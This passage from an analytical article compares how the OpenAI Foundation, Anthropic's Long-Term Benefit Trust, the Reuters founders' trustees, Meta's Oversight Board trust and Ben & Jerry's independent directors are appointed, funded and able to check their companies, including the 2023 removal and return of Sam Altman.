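OpenAI says it put most of the same people on the Foundation's and the company's boards to avoid "fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, because a Foundation director who attends the company's board meetings hears about a failed test at the same time as the other directors, while Anthropic's trustees have to wait for a report or know what to ask for.

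The drawback of this overlap is that the Foundation's vote mostly repeats the company's. Suppose the nine company directors, who also sit on the Foundation's board, vote five to four to release a model, and the Foundation's board then considers replacing some of the majority. If no one changes their mind and the two observers, who are directors only of the Foundation, side with the four dissenters, they win six to five. If the company's board had voted six to three, the dissenters and observers would lose six to five. The two observers can therefore change the outcome only when the directors they oversee are closely divided.

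The nine would also vote on their own seats and their colleagues'. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group in October 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A 10% fall in the value of that stake would have cost the charity $13 billion. Because the charity's budget is directly tied to the company's share price, a director who cares about its work has a reason to dislike delay, even though the money doesn't go to the directors. Anthropic's Trust owns nothing that can fall in value, and the worry there is about gifts that might one day reach a trustee's employer.

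A strong staff could help the OpenAI Foundation's board form its own views. According to Inside Philanthropy, OpenAI began looking for an executive director for the Foundation in March 2026 and had not named one by mid-year. The Foundation had hired a finance chief and a director of operations, who was an early OpenAI employee.

### What two attorneys general required

OpenAI's first restructuring proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds charitable assets, could object, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. The attorneys general's conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

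Both states required some separation between the boards but worded the requirement slightly differently. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the Foundation's safety committee, to be off the company's board within a year. Kolter and Christiano satisfy that. California required "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the longer-serving directors should have given up a company seat by 28 October 2026. In its announcement, the Foundation links Christiano's appointment to its commitments to the two states but does not say that it meets California's requirement.

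California might well accept Christiano, since the purpose was to have a second director with no duty to the company. Before the three new directors arrived, seven of the eight Foundation directors (88%) also sat on the company's board. Taking one of them off the company's board would have cut that share to 75%. Adding Christiano instead, along with two people who joined both boards, cut it only to 82%.

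OpenAI's strongest safeguard is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can halt a model's release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits, and a contract gives it what the California memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over releases.

The committee's membership has also become more independent. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, and it could only make recommendations, according to OpenAI (2024). By late 2025 Kolter led it, though Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members sat on the OpenAI board. If those three are still members, Christiano's arrival means that three of the five members sit on the company's board and two do not. Under majority voting, the two outsiders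 would need the vote of one of the other three to stop a release.

The committee also has to decide to step in. Under the company's safety framework, as Stokel-Walker describes it, internal advisers assess a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release.

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' financial interests. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed OpenAI's rule as "a critical foundational requirement".

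OpenAI also has an outside enforcer, which Anthropic lacks. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors. California can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

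The attorneys general's oversight is also limited. They are elected politicians with many other cases, and California relied on information from OpenAI, according to the state's memorandum. They also cannot stop the Foundation's directors from being deferential. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

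### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's directors once imposed their will on the company for four days in November 2023. At the time, a single board of six governed all of OpenAI. Two members were executives, Altman and Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders without shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

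On 17 November those four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chair. They could legally do this without going through a second board, as Anthropic's trustees would have to, and no shareholder could overrule them.

Brockman resigned the same day. The directors appointed an interim chief executive, then named a different one two days later. They gave staff almost no explanation. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, so employees could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. On 21 November the directors agreed to take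 Altman back. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

An independent review later found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode is therefore an imperfect test of what happens when overseers object to a dangerous model. But trust and safety may be hard to separate here. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and directors cannot judge safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

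Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024 along with three new directors, NTD reported in *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board of directors amid reshuffle*. One of them, Fidji Simo, joined OpenAI's management in 2025 to run its applications business. Anthropic similarly recruited Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from its Trust a year later.

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring back to the crisis. If that is right, the directors' defeat not only lost them their seats but also began a process in which the nonprofit nearly lost control of the company. Two state officials, whom neither Altman nor the staff could replace, prevented that loss when the nonprofit's own board did not.

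Anthropic's trustees would start from a weaker legal position than OpenAI's directors had, but their position might be easier in practice. Replacing a director would leave the chief executive in his job, so employees would have less reason to revolt. The danger would come if the new directors later tried to dismiss him. They would then need a successor the staff would accept and reasons they were willing to publish, both of which OpenAI's directors lacked.

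### Reuters and its outside nominators

When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, its newspaper owners feared that a buyer might ignore the principles they had agreed on in 1941 to keep the agency independent and free from bias. They created the Founders Share Company to hold a single special share. Its directors are known as trustees. It was renamed the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company after a merger in 2008.

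Thomson Reuters's trustees formally appoint their own successors, but a nomination committee finds and proposes the candidates. The company's annual reports describe a committee that includes two judges of the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The trustees have five places on it and the company's board has two. Candidates therefore have to satisfy people who gain nothing from pleasing the trustees or the managers. Trustees serve five-year terms, for at most 15 years in total.

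Anthropic could copy this and still let its trustees choose new trustees. A committee that included, for example, a national academy of sciences and a retired judge could propose candidates. This would partly address the concern that the company may be drawing up the list itself.

The Reuters trustees were flexible even though they had outside nominators. Their first principle is that Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction", and their special share lets them outvote almost anyone who acquires 15% of the company. But in 2007 they approved an exception for the Thomson family's holding company, which had proposed a merger that would give it about 53%. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that Reuters's survival came before the principles, because they would mean nothing if the agency could not survive on its own.

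He may have been right, and the agency has kept its reputation under its new owner. But if Anthropic's management wanted to release a model early, it could make almost the same argument to the trustees. Even independently selected trustees would have to decide how to answer it.

The comparison is limited because the Reuters trustees guard against a takeover and watch over the principles, but do not choose the company's directors. It is much easier to see whether someone has bought 15% of a company than whether a director is taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

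### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board so that outsiders could rule on disputed decisions to remove or keep posts. The board began hearing cases in 2020. Meta did not want to pay the members directly, so it funds the board through a trust. The trustees approve the board's budget and formally appoint its members. They can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case.

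Meta appoints the trustees of the Oversight Board Trust. By that measure they are less independent than Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors. Meta's trustees have included Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a Yale law professor, neither of whom depends on Meta's approval for a living. Still, Meta could look for less independent replacements when seats fall vacant.

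Meta's trustees are better protected financially than Anthropic's. Meta put $130 million into its trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back what it has given if it dislikes a ruling. Anthropic paid its own Trust at a rate of about $11 million a year in 2026, and at that rate a gift the size of Meta's first would support the Trust for more than 11 years. Such an endowment would cost Anthropic very little relative to the company's present value, and the trustees could hire critics of the company without worrying about next year's budget.

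Meta's Oversight Board is well funded, but Meta has promised to obey it only on individual posts, not on general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that the company had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure, but it had no power to overrule the changes. The trustees have even less power, since they have no say in who runs Meta. Anthropic's trustees choose a majority of their company's board, so it matters much more than it would at Meta that the company has no formal say in selecting them.

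### New eligibility rules at Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement gave the ice-cream maker a board whose independent directors would protect its social mission and the integrity of its brand. These directors hold a majority of the seats and choose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

This arrangement held for two decades before breaking down over politics. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company the next year, and the independent directors sued. The two sides settled, but in November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of trying to silence the brand on Gaza. Unilever denied wrongdoing. In 2025 it separated its ice-cream brands into a new listed company, the Magnum Ice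 Cream Company, which became the parent of Ben & Jerry's.

In December 2025 new rules barred anyone from serving on the Ben & Jerry's board for more than nine years and required members to follow Magnum's code of conduct. The term limit made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors ineligible, as all three had served much longer. After an audit of the brand's charitable foundation, Magnum had already said that Mittal no longer met the criteria for the post. She rejected the audit's findings. Ben Cohen, a co-founder of the brand, accused Magnum of seizing power from the board.

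A nine-year limit is reasonable, and Britain's corporate governance code uses the same figure. Magnum could fairly say it was modernising a board that had gone too long without new members. But it applied the limit at once, during a lawsuit, to the person leading the other side. It would have been more neutral to count the nine years from the date of the new rule, or to let the sitting directors finish their terms.

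The independent directors had kept the right to choose their successors, but this did not protect them because someone else could decide who was eligible. Anthropic's trustees would have the same weakness if the company or its founders could change the qualifications for a seat without the trustees' consent. For example, a rule barring trustees from holding other jobs would have disqualified nearly every trustee so far, with no need to dismiss anyone. The rules on amending the trust agreement therefore matter as much as the rules on appointments.

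Ben & Jerry's was a subsidiary with a single owner, and its independent directors had no say in who ran the parent company. Anthropic has no parent, and its trustees elect most of its directors, so a hostile change would be harder to make. A change that all seven of Anthropic's founders wanted would be a closer parallel to the Ben & Jerry's case.

### The five bodies compared

Only Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation can elect most of a large company's directors. The other three bodies have narrower roles, so their rules would not necessarily suit the Trust. The Trust could fairly easily adopt an endowment or a nomination committee, but a 15-year limit on service would be of little use because most of its members have left within three years.

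| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Reuters Founders Share Company | Oversight Board's trust | Ben & Jerry's independent directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | Sitting directors | Sitting trustees, from names put forward by a committee with outside members | Meta | Sitting independent directors |
| Term length | One year, renewable, under the 2023 rules | None in the 2025 undertakings | Five years, up to 15 in all | Set by the trust agreement | Up to nine years in all since December 2025 |
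| Financial ties | Trustees may hold no shares; the company pays them $400,000 a year | The Foundation held 26% of the company in October 2025 | The body holds one special voting share | Meta's gifts, which it cannot take back | The parent owns the business |
| Overlap with the company | None | Nine of 11 are also company directors | None, but two company directors help to nominate | None | They share a board with people the parent chooses |
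| Required expertise | AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, as an aim | None in the 2025 undertakings | No particular field | No particular field | No particular field |
| Published rules | Trust agreement, since October 2026 | Undertakings to two states | Articles of association | Trust agreement and the board's charter | Merger agreement |
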